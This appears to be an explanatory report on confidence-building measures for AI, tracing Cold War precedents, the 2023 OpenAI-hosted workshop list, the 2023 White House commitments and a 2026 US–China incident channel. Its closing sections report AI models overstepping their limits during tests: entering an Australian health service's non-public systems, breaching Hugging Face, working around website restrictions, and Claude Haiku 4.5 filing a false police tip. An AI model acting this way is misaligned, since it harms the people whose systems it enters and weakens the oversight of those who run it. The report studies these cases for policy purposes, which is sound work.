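# Frontier AI companies as authors of and actors in AI confidence-building proposals

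## What is a confidence-building measure, and where do AI companies come in?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's behaviour more predictable to its rivals and so lowers the risk of conflict. Examples include a direct line between two leaders and advance warning of a large military exercise. The idea took shape in Cold War Europe, and in the 2020s researchers, diplomats and AI companies have tried to apply it to artificial intelligence. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the systems that governments worry about, some of their employees have helped to write the proposals, and many of the proposals could not work without the companies.

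CBMs are meant to prevent wars that neither side wants. Governments see only part of each other's forces, so a general who watches foreign troops gather near the border may not be able to tell an exercise from an invasion. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a list of military CBMs for states to draw on. Its web page *Military Confidence-Building Measures* states that their short-term aim is to correct mistaken ideas about a rival's motives. A hotline does very little to stop a government that has already decided to attack, and according to an older UNODA page, CBMs succeed only if the states concerned share a desire to avoid escalation.

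### Three Cold War cases

The direct hotline between Washington and Moscow is the most familiar example. American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement to set it up in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither government gave up any missiles for it. The White House (1963) presented the link as a first step to reduce the "risk of war occurring by accident or miscalculation". It was a telegraph, not a telephone. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that it ran over one wire circuit and one radio circuit and was used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

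Notice of military exercises came twelve years later, when 35 states from both blocs and neutral Europe agreed the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). A state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops would notify all the others at least 21 days ahead, giving the exercise's purpose, area and expected dates, and the types and numbers of forces. States could also invite foreign observers and decide how many came. For the Soviet Union, most of whose territory lay outside Europe, the measure covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European frontiers. The signatories described notification as voluntary.

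Routine notice also makes unannounced movements informative. If states normally report large exercises three weeks ahead, a large force that assembles without a report is a warning.

At Stockholm in 1986, the same group of states added ways to verify what they reported. As the Cold War ended, they agreed to exchange military information every year under the Vienna Document, which the CSCE later recorded as adopted on 17 November 1990. According to *Ensuring military transparency*, published by the CSCE's successor, the OSCE, officials from 56 states came to Vienna each December with figures on their armed forces, manpower and major weapons.

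### How a CBM differs from arms control

On 19 November 1990, two days after the Vienna Document, members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Unlike the Vienna Document, the treaty was legally binding and set ceilings on weapons. Neither alliance could have more than 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. The OSCE notes that states had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy whatever exceeded the limits.

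A CBM usually leaves a state's capabilities unchanged and gives its rivals better information about them, while an arms control treaty typically caps or cuts the capabilities themselves. If the members of an alliance had 25,000 tanks between them, for example, they could satisfy the Vienna Document's data exchange by reporting all 25,000 accurately, but the CFE Treaty would require them to destroy 5,000.

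The White House called the hotline a step forward in arms control, and some CBMs do restrain military activity. For example, the 1999 version of the Vienna Document limited how often states could hold their largest exercises, those with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. But Puscas finds that states have promoted such restraints mostly in bilateral or regional deals, and that in multilateral talks they have promoted them less often than measures of openness or cooperation.

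States disagree about whether CBMs help or hinder binding rules. A 2018 UN disarmament agenda treated CBMs as a possible baseline for such rules. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, however, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement have insisted that CBMs must not replace a treaty, while Türkiye has wanted to prioritize CBMs and proceed step by step. CBMs could displace a treaty because a government that has just signed a promise to share information can tell its critics that it has acted. The same concern applies to AI proposals that offer disclosure but no limits on development.

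The UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament, which is partway through a two-year study of CBMs, has also recently raised some doubt about how much disclosure achieves. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board observed that openness had historically seemed an effective safeguard, but that "transparency alone is no longer a sufficient mechanism of accountability". This finding is interim, and the board was thinking more about contested narratives and disinformation than about AI laboratories. Still, it comes from a body that strongly favours CBMs.

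### The four categories, and one that is missing

Most discussion of CBMs for AI companies goes back to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted. The proceedings group their measures under four headings, drawing from the UNODA list.

Communication and coordination measures, such as hotlines, named points of contact and advance notice of exercises, reduce misunderstanding between the parties. Observation and verification measures let outsiders check what a state has declared, for instance through invited observers or surveillance flights. Cooperation and integration measures bring rivals together to hold a joint exercise, for example, or to investigate an explosion at an ammunition store. Transparency measures make information about capabilities, rules or procedures available to others.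 Shoker and colleagues add that the categories overlap. A yearly exchange of troop data, for example, is both communication and transparency.

The UN's current list does not quite match the 2023 categories. It has five headings, and transparency is not among them; UNODA puts exchanges of data on budgets, doctrine and weapons under communication. Two of the UN headings, "training and education" and "military constraint", have no counterpart among the 2023 categories. Training is still partly covered, because Shoker and colleagues note that tabletop exercises can count as education. Under military constraint, UNODA lists restrictions on the number of weapons in use, limits on troop movements and bans on live-fire drills.

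Not much can be concluded from this alone. Much of the UN's constraint list concerns border posts, landmines and demilitarised zones, which have no obvious equivalent for software. Shoker and colleagues also argue that states rarely restrict their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same, which is a reason for pessimism about limits in general. But Puscas kept constraint as a category in a framework for AI, and suggested that states might agree not to use AI in certain high-risk settings. The category therefore does carry over to AI, at least for limits on use.

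### Why AI strains a tool made for states

Under the Cold War measures, the government that made a promise also controlled what the promise covered. This was convenient because a defence ministry can count its own tanks and knows about the exercises it is planning.

Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and users can adapt to many tasks. Shoker and colleagues point out that most of the developers are not governments. Even the developers learn some of what a model can do only when testers probe it after training. A government may therefore know less about the most capable model on its territory than a few dozen employees of a private company do. Participants at the 2023 workshop said that officials may struggle to give assurances to other countries if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. Similarly, if a company has seen its model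 behave dangerously and has not disclosed it, a minister can sincerely deny that anything has happened.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed, according to the American account of their summit, to set up a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for very advanced AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the arrangement as a CBM rather than arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of enforcement or verification. If something alarming happened inside an American company's data centre, the company's staff would probably know first, and Washington could use the channel only after hearing from them.

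The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, offers a partial precedent. As a CBM, its members declare their research centres, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease to one another. Puscas describes these declarations as scant and inconsistent, and warns that a state may declare no major changes despite significant advances in its biotech industry. A lack of trained staff explains some of this, but Puscas considers unwillingness the bigger problem. For AI, better information from companies would close one gap but would not make an unwilling government report.

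In outer space, by contrast, when governments could not agree on how to carry out CBMs, commercial operators developed their own best practices to protect their investments. Puscas calls these "unofficial CBMs". The United Nations board found that existing measures largely suit dealings between states. It called for better ways to build trust between states and private actors and to bring industry's technical knowledge into the design of CBMs. Its full recommendations are due in June 2027.

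### Four roles for a company

"Involving industry" can mean several things, and proposals often don't specify which. Shoker and colleagues, for example, write that either AI labs or governments could implement their measures, but which of the two does so makes a large difference to a company.

A company is an *author* when its staff help write the proposal. It then influences which measures the proposal lists and how demanding they are, without taking on any duty.

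An AI company is a *party* to a confidence-building measure when it takes on a duty itself. For example, it might promise to alert its competitors or a foreign government within a day of discovering a dangerous failure.

A company can also be a *source of information* for a measure whose only parties are governments. The state promises to send the alert, and the company supplies the facts. The state is accountable for the promise, although it may be unable to check independently whether the facts are complete.

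Finally, a company is an *object of verification* when outsiders examine its models, records or computers to check whether someone has kept a promise. The company may not have made the promise itself. For example, if two governments agreed that no one in either country would train a certain kind of model, inspectors would have to examine companies.

In 2013, a group of UN experts on outer space made a similar distinction. They recommended asking of any measure who should implement it and, separately, who will be able to confirm that it has been implemented. Under the Helsinki and Vienna agreements, states did both. A single AI company could fill all four roles at once and help write the terms of its own inspection.

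Company staff can also take part in diplomacy without their employer becoming a party to any agreement. *Track 2 talks* are unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries, who speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments. In *track 1.5 talks*, officials also attend, typically in a private capacity. States seem comfortable with such talks. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates rated possible AI measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability. Track 2 exchanges between scientists averaged 3.5, among the highest scores, while a proposal for a new intergovernmental forum on AI safety scored 2.8. The delegates were a small, selected group, so the scores are only a rough guide to what governments in general would accept.

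### Signals, talk and capture

The argument about companies also uses terms from economics and political science. A *costly signal* is an act that persuades because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. For example, disbanding the tank divisions on a border is a costly signal because a government that planned to invade would need them. *Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker can make with almost no effort or risk, whether it is true or false, such as a declaration of peaceful intent.

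A CBM can be useful even if it is inexpensive, and UNODA observes that most have modest financial costs. The hotline carried only words, but it could help because both governments dreaded an accidental nuclear war and so had reason to tell the truth about accidents. Words are harder to trust when the speaker gains from misleading the listener. A company that reports on the safety of its own product has customers, investors and regulators to reassure, so its report deserves more trust if a false one would harm the company.

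*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of rules by the regulated industry to serve its own interests. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, when officials who lack expertise rely on the industry's and adopt its assumptions too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wants Washington to work closely with AI developers to prepare for talks with China. It calls the developers "the world's foremost experts on the products they are building" and in the same passage tells officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind. That advice is sensible, but hard to follow for officials who have no other source of expertise. Knowing a company's interests also doesn't establish whether a particular measure is a case of capture, since a measure that suits a company may also be a good one.

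## Who wrote the 2023 list of measures for foundation models, and what is on it?

OpenAI published the proceedings of the 2023 workshop on its website on 1 August that year. Its Geopolitics Team hosted the workshop with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research centre at the University of California. Sarah Shoker led the OpenAI team, which, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, studied how artificial general intelligence might affect international security. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher, founded the Berkeley lab.

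People from AI labs, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then designed possible measures in breakout groups. They focused on three dangers: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation that begins with a misunderstanding. Shoker and colleagues attribute most suggestions to "participants" and do not record who proposed or opposed them, so readers cannot tell from the proceedings whether company staff pushed for a particular measure or kept another off the list.

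### The 23 authors

Ten of the 23 authors worked for AI companies: five for OpenAI, two for Anthropic, two for Hugging Face (which hosts open models) and one for Microsoft. None worked for Google or Meta. The other 13 came from universities and think tanks: seven from Berkeley, two from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one from the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI and Berkeley, the two host institutions, supplied 12 of the 23 authors.

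No author worked for a Chinese institution, although China is the rival state in one of the main examples, and none listed a government or public agency as an employer. Officials may still have taken part, because the authors include government among the sectors represented and mention that some participants chose to remain anonymous. But no state publicly endorsed the list, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably see it as an American document.

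A share of 10 in 23 is only a rough measure of company influence, because people could qualify as authors by contributing ideas at the workshop, by writing, or by commenting on drafts. The contribution notes on Shoker and colleagues' web page are more informative. They credit Shoker and Reddie with organising the workshop and setting the direction of the paper, and only Shoker's note mentions writing. Shoker, an OpenAI employee, therefore probably contributed the most to the text.

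The proceedings also carry a disclaimer that their claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation. The companies' employees were authors, but this did not commit the companies to anything. For example, Anthropic did not promise to share incidents when two of its staff signed a paper that recommended it.

### The eight measures

The paper's abstract lists six measures because it combines red teaming with table-top exercises, while the introduction lists them separately, making seven. The body adds an eighth, "policies and procedures", that appears in neither. The table below covers all eight. Shoker and colleagues rarely say explicitly who should carry out a measure, so the third column lists the actors their description suggests.

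| Measure | What it involves | Who would carry it out | Weakness the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct links between rival states, to establish who or what caused an incident and to explain red lines | States | The other side may not answer, and may not see the same risks |
| Incident sharing | Telling others about failures, misuse and near misses, perhaps through a common database | Both | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident, why parties would join, or how to ensure accurate reports |
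| Transparency reports, model cards and system cards | Documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Companies, and armed forces for their own systems | Outsiders struggle to check the contents, and rivals may exaggerate or under-report |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or hidden marks that identify AI-generated content | Companies, and states for official material | People can remove or forge watermarks, and some developers and states may not want them |
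| Policies and procedures | Publishing how a state tests and approves AI systems | States | Hardly any, beyond a remark that the American example does not satisfy everyone |
| Collaborative red teaming | Joint probing of models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Both | Arms-export rules complicate tests that touch on weapons |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearsing the response to an imagined crisis | Mainly states, sometimes through unofficial experts | Hard to organise where trust is low |
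| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Pooling tests, and examples of requests that models should refuse | Companies | Export rules again, and refusals cover only dangers that somebody has already found |

Companies have a clear part in five of the eight measures. CSET, where two of the authors worked, announced the proceedings of Shoker and colleagues as six measures that "could be applied by AI labs". That overstates what labs can do, since an AI lab cannot set up a hotline between two armies.

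The case for hotlines draws on a 1988 accident in which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. It later identified the plane correctly, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had recognised the plane as civilian but trusted Aegis and said nothing. If AI takes on more of the work of identifying targets, a state that has fired by mistake may need to explain quickly that a machine misled its crew. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge using older technology as a stand-in, because the risks from foundation models themselves were still "nascent or empirically unconfirmed".

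The proceedings also acknowledge that a hotline can fail. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. One analyst thought the Chinese side saw transparency as a disadvantage, and another thought its officers feared blame for passing on bad news. Participants therefore wanted other measures, such as joint tests and incident reports, to give both sides a shared understanding of the risks before a crisis. The proceedings do not settle whether a company should be included on the hotline at all.

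On incident sharing, participants suggested a database of international security incidents that foundation models had caused. Two public databases of AI incidents already existed, but as of April 2023 they consisted mostly of journalists' investigations, so they were likely to miss anything that only a developer's staff had seen. Participants distinguished dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The simplest arrangement they considered was an informal meeting between labs that already knew each other. A more ambitious one was an international body like the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks.

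A more technical problem with system cards is that they often describe the "base" model, before the developer has adjusted it with human feedback, which usually makes it safer, and released it to the public. Outsiders who can use only the public version cannot reproduce the results, and a foreign government cannot tell an honest card from a misleading one. The paper therefore recommends that developers back up cards with joint red teaming.

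Provenance methods attach a record to a file, such as a cryptographically protected note of which model made an image and who has edited it. Watermarks are hidden in the content itself. In text, the model can favour unusual sequences of words or word fragments that a detector later recognises. Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and ordinary JPEG compression can remove some image watermarks. Attackers can also add a watermark to genuine material. In a crisis, this would be worse than removing one, because a government could dismiss real footage as fake. According to the paper, states also sometimes prefer technologies that cannot be traced back to them.

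Two events could serve as examples for joint testing. Several AI companies were about to open their models to public red teaming at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2023. Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise hosted by a NATO-affiliated centre, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. The paper argues that red teaming a foundation model takes little background in machine learning, since much of the work is finding out what the model can do, so diplomats could take part and learn from it. In a table-top exercise, the same people would practise responding to an accident. The paper suggests UNIDIR as a possible host for such exercises.

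Dataset sharing is the measure closest to the companies' daily work. Each lab needs examples of dangerous requests, such as those about chemical or biological weapons, to train and test its model's refusals. Small labs often cannot pay for the experts who write these examples. A shared dataset would help them and let everyone measure refusals in the same way.

Under the neglected eighth measure, states would explain how they make sure their AI systems are safe. A state could publish its testing methods or its minimum standards of performance. If that revealed too much, it could name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or only define which capabilities need extra approval. The proceedings cite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example. Companies could do the same, for instance by publishing who decides whether to release a model, but the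 proceedings do not propose that.

### Why these measures?

Shoker and colleagues begin with the reluctance of states to limit themselves while their rivals remain free. Their example is a French defence ethics committee, which advised France to continue research on autonomy in weapons partly because its enemies might develop such weapons. That example concerns weapons under state control, but the leading foundation models belonged to companies. Shoker and colleagues do not discuss whether a company would accept limits.

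The paper next argues that rival labs can cooperate on safety and keep their advances to themselves, because a model's performance and its safety are separate fields of research. The ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. A lab can teach others how to produce that refusal without teaching them how to build a better model. The paper calls this an "unintended silver-lining" and says that AI labs know about it, "which is why commercial labs are often willing to open-source safety research" on evaluations and provenance.

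A policy paper with ten company authors is rarely this direct about a commercial motive. The argument also explains much of the list, since system cards, watermarks and refusal datasets mostly preserve a developer's technical lead. But safety and performance are harder to separate than the argument assumes. The same authors describe red teaming as a way to discover capabilities, and a thorough report on what a model can do is useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The argument is therefore stronger for provenance tools, such as watermarks, than for test results.

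"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" also argues for voluntary measures over formal rules. UN talks on conventional weapons cover only weapons, so they leave out most generative AI. Treaties take years to negotiate, and foundation models change faster than that. A CBM can start with a few parties and grow more specific over time, and states can drop it if it does not work. Being able to leave easily attracts cautious governments, but it also makes the measure less reliable for anyone who depends on it.

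### What the authors set aside

The list does not cover cyber risks. In a footnote, Shoker and colleagues explain that legal experts, NATO and a UN group had already done so much work on state behaviour in cyberspace that the subject deserved its own forum.

Verification is one of the paper's four categories, but it gets two paragraphs, and none of the eight measures belongs mainly to it. The paper cites the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as examples of third-party verification, although the biological treaty has never had an inspectorate. According to the paper's conclusion, some countries may expect CBMs to put them at a disadvantage, and this could make intrusive monitoring politically impossible in the near term.

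Most of the verification passage is about hardware. Software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, so efforts to control AI misuse had focused on chips, chiefly through American export controls against Russia and China. The authors doubt that this will be enough. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and anyone can adapt an open model or pay for access to a commercial one. Denying a state new technology also doesn't control how it uses the technology it already has.

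Two of the breakout groups independently brought up an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The authors call the analogy "potentially problematic" and do not develop it. Participants did discuss attracting members by offering states that accepted monitoring the use of shared testing facilities, and later data and subsidies for their young companies. The authors concede that this might not tempt countries that already have plenty of data, such as the United States and China, the two countries whose membership would matter most.

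### Where the ideas came from

Several items on the list go back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which addressed the different problem of how AI developers could prove that they act responsibly. Companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them. The report therefore proposed ways to support "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence can show whether they are likely to be true.

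The earlier report had 59 authors, including ten from OpenAI, five from Google and one from Intel. Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI signed both it and the 2023 proceedings, as did Andrew Lohn, who moved from the RAND Corporation to CSET in between. Reddie attended the April 2019 workshop in San Francisco that led to the earlier report. Unlike the 2023 proceedings, that report named the workshop's 35 attendees and identified the groups the organisers had failed to include.

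Two of the report's ten recommendations, red teaming and incident sharing, reappear on the 2023 list. Brundage and colleagues had already identified the main obstacle to incident sharing, which is that reporting an incident embarrasses the company that does it and benefits everyone else. They suggested that a neutral third party collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. The 2023 participants mentioned similar remedies but still listed the incentive problem as unresolved, so the idea had not advanced much in three years.

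Other recommendations from the 2020 report were left off the 2023 list. The report called for a task force on third-party auditing, and one form of audit it considered was an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions. It also recommended that at least one lab measure precisely how much computing power a project used. If a company reports 1,000 units of computing for its declared projects and an auditor finds that it has 5,000, the auditor can ask what the rest is for. These were modest requests for research and a pilot, and the report said explicitly that it was not calling for uniform, comprehensive reporting. Still, they would have given outsiders a way to catch a false statement, which most of the 2023 measures lack.

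The two papers also differ in tone on hardware. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and each performs a known number of operations per second. Code and trained models cost almost nothing to copy. They presented the idea as exploratory. It is compatible with the later doubts about export bans, since counting chips could help inspectors verify an agreement even if the bans fail to prevent misuse. But the 2023 proceedings discuss only the bans. They also omit the earlier report's concern that cooperation between competing labs can breach antitrust law and that American courts have rejected safety as a defence.

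The other source was research on military AI. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Cold War CBMs offered a model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Scharre was also one of the 59 authors in 2020, and Lauren Kahn commented on drafts of the 2023 proceedings. Two of the proceedings' main arguments for CBMs come from Horowitz and Kahn's work: states can modify CBMs easily, and small steps can grow into formal rules.

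In that research, the parties were armed forces responsible for their own ships and drones, while the 2020 report was about companies accountable to users and regulators. The 2023 list combined the two approaches, offering methods for holding companies to their commitments as a way to reduce tension between states.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Three companies whose employees helped write the proceedings were also making similar promises in the United States. On 21 July 2023, eleven days before the proceedings appeared, the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including these three, had accepted voluntary commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from an American privacy group, names the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September,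 according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, four of which have close counterparts on the 2023 list. Under those four, the companies would red-team their models, partly with outside experts. They would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would also develop provenance or watermarking for audio and visual content and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits.

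The other four commitments have no direct equivalent on the workshop's list. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. They promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, as Brundage and colleagues had recommended in 2020. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments do not include the hotlines or table-top exercises on the workshop's list.

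The White House text is more specific than the proceedings about what to test. It lists biological, chemical and radiological risks, and the ability of models to copy themselves and control physical systems. It also includes cyber capabilities, which the proceedings set aside. But where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. The watermarking commitment does not cover text.

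Neither document had any means of enforcement. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments included outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The overlap does not prove that the companies wrote their domestic promises into an international list. Shoker and colleagues call the match between their red-teaming proposal and an earlier White House announcement coincidental, and people working on AI safety in 2023 were discussing the same few ideas. But Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suggestions were "already being developed as consumer protections". They think most of the remaining work would be persuading governments and companies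 that the same steps also help international security.

A label that identifies a fake video helps an American voter. It builds confidence between states only if officials in a rival country believe that it is accurate and that the American government would not tamper with it. The White House commitments did not address this, because the companies made them to the American government and public. The promise to share information refers to "governments" but names only the United States.

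### What became of the team

In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, an essay from early 2026, Shoker recounts leading the Geopolitics Team for about three years, then moving to two other teams before leaving OpenAI in June 2025. Shoker does not say in the essay what happened to the Geopolitics Team afterwards.

When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. In 2024 it replaced the ban with language that Shoker found light on specifics. Relying only on public reporting, Shoker concludes that frontier AI companies have no coherent policies on military use and keep their public descriptions vague so that their leaders can preserve "optionality". The 2023 proceedings had suggested that states publish which AI capabilities need special approval and who gives it. Three years later, Shoker, their lead author, wanted the companies to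 be "significantly more forthright" with the public and their employees about their own rules.

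## Would companies be parties to hotlines and incident alerts?

The hotlines on the 2023 list would link "competitor states", and Shoker and colleagues do not suggest giving developers their own line. Their proposal for incident sharing gives companies a larger role, because labs could exchange reports directly, through a trusted third party, or through a body like the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that handle cyberattacks. When a company reports a break-in to a national CERT, the team can warn other likely victims and contact its counterparts abroad.

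Companies that exchange reports under an agreement are parties to it. Under a system like that of computer emergency response teams (CERTs), a company might have to report to its own country's team, while only the teams deal with each other. The company would then be a party to the domestic arrangement but only supply information to the international one.

A good reason to keep companies off a hotline is that they cannot credibly assure a rival government that nobody ordered an accident. The developer may be the only one who can explain what happened, because it has the records of what its model did, but it does not speak for its country's armed forces or intelligence services. More callers would also make a hotline easier to abuse. Shoker and colleagues worry that, in a world with three major military powers, one could exploit crisis communication between the other two. They also expect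 deepfakes that can hold a live conversation. A government would find it harder to authenticate calls from a dozen companies than from one foreign ministry.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the US–China incident channel before the two presidents met in Washington. Both governments then confirmed it in short statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In its fact sheet, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", or super intelligence, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese statement is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents".

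The difference may only be in vocabulary, because the Trump administration often uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if American officials apply the term only to the most advanced models, the Chinese version of the agreement could cover an incident with an older or cheaper model that the American version would not.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An accident with an AI-guided weapon could plausibly be handled through either the AI safety channel or the military one. ABC News describes the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details".

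Nobody outside the two governments seems to know who operates the AI channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff it, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The statements give developers no role. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The companies that own the models are at most sources of information for these notifications, and no public document obliges them to provide it.

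Chinese commentary also treats the channel as a matter for governments. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) argues that both countries need to learn immediately when a model escapes or gets out of control. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so the article is a useful guide to official thinking, though not a statement of policy. The article calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and the consequences of failing to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had very little time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November.

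The choice of staff could decide whether the channel lasts. An earlier AI dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The arrangement ended with the change of administration in Washington. The delegations were also badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. An alert about a misbehaving model would probably begin as an engineer's account of computer logs, so it would help if the person receiving it could understand that account.

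### Did the November meeting take place?

Public reports do not settle this. The White House had promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government had promised it "in November". On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to the ChinaTechNews article *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date.

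Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent presents human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip. Neither article mentions a session of the officials' dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next session as scheduled for that month.

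Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but a talk between presidents would not replace the officials' session, because the open questions are about thresholds, deadlines and staff.

### Where would an alert begin?

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The US–China channel could not have carried a warning about the incident even if it had existed in June, because Australia is not a party to it.

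Suppose that the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's database instead. For Beijing to receive an alert through the channel:

1. Someone at OpenAI would have to notice, probably by reading the records of what the model did.
2. OpenAI would have to decide that the event was serious and tell an American agency.
3. Officials there would have to judge that it met the threshold for an alert, and remove anything too sensitive to send.
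4. The American operator of the channel would have to reach a Chinese counterpart who could act on the message.

In the meantime, Chinese administrators might detect the intrusion themselves. They would see someone using American computers to get into a government system and would have good reason to suspect spies. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

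In July 2026, a month after the Australian incident, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts open models. This time the victim was a private company, and no government was training the models or running the servers, so the first people in a position to notice worked for OpenAI or Hugging Face. An alert to another government would therefore have had to start at one of the two companies and pass through Washington.

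A useful alert would have needed information from both companies. A victim can see that someone has broken in, but may not be able to tell whether the intruder is a model on a test or a human criminal. The developer can match the intrusion to its own records, if it checks them.

Beijing could have had a legitimate interest in hearing about the break-in. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek distribute their models through Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered a file there could harm users in many countries. But the terms published so far do not make clear whether a break-in at a private American company would count as an incident.

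### A false tip to the police

In other cases the victim cannot raise the alarm. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

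In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had the tip but no indication that an AI model had written it during a test, and only Anthropic could establish that. The same would be true if a model sent a false warning to a foreign embassy or an air traffic authority. In a crisis between states, two months would be far too long to wait for that information, and even two days might be too long.

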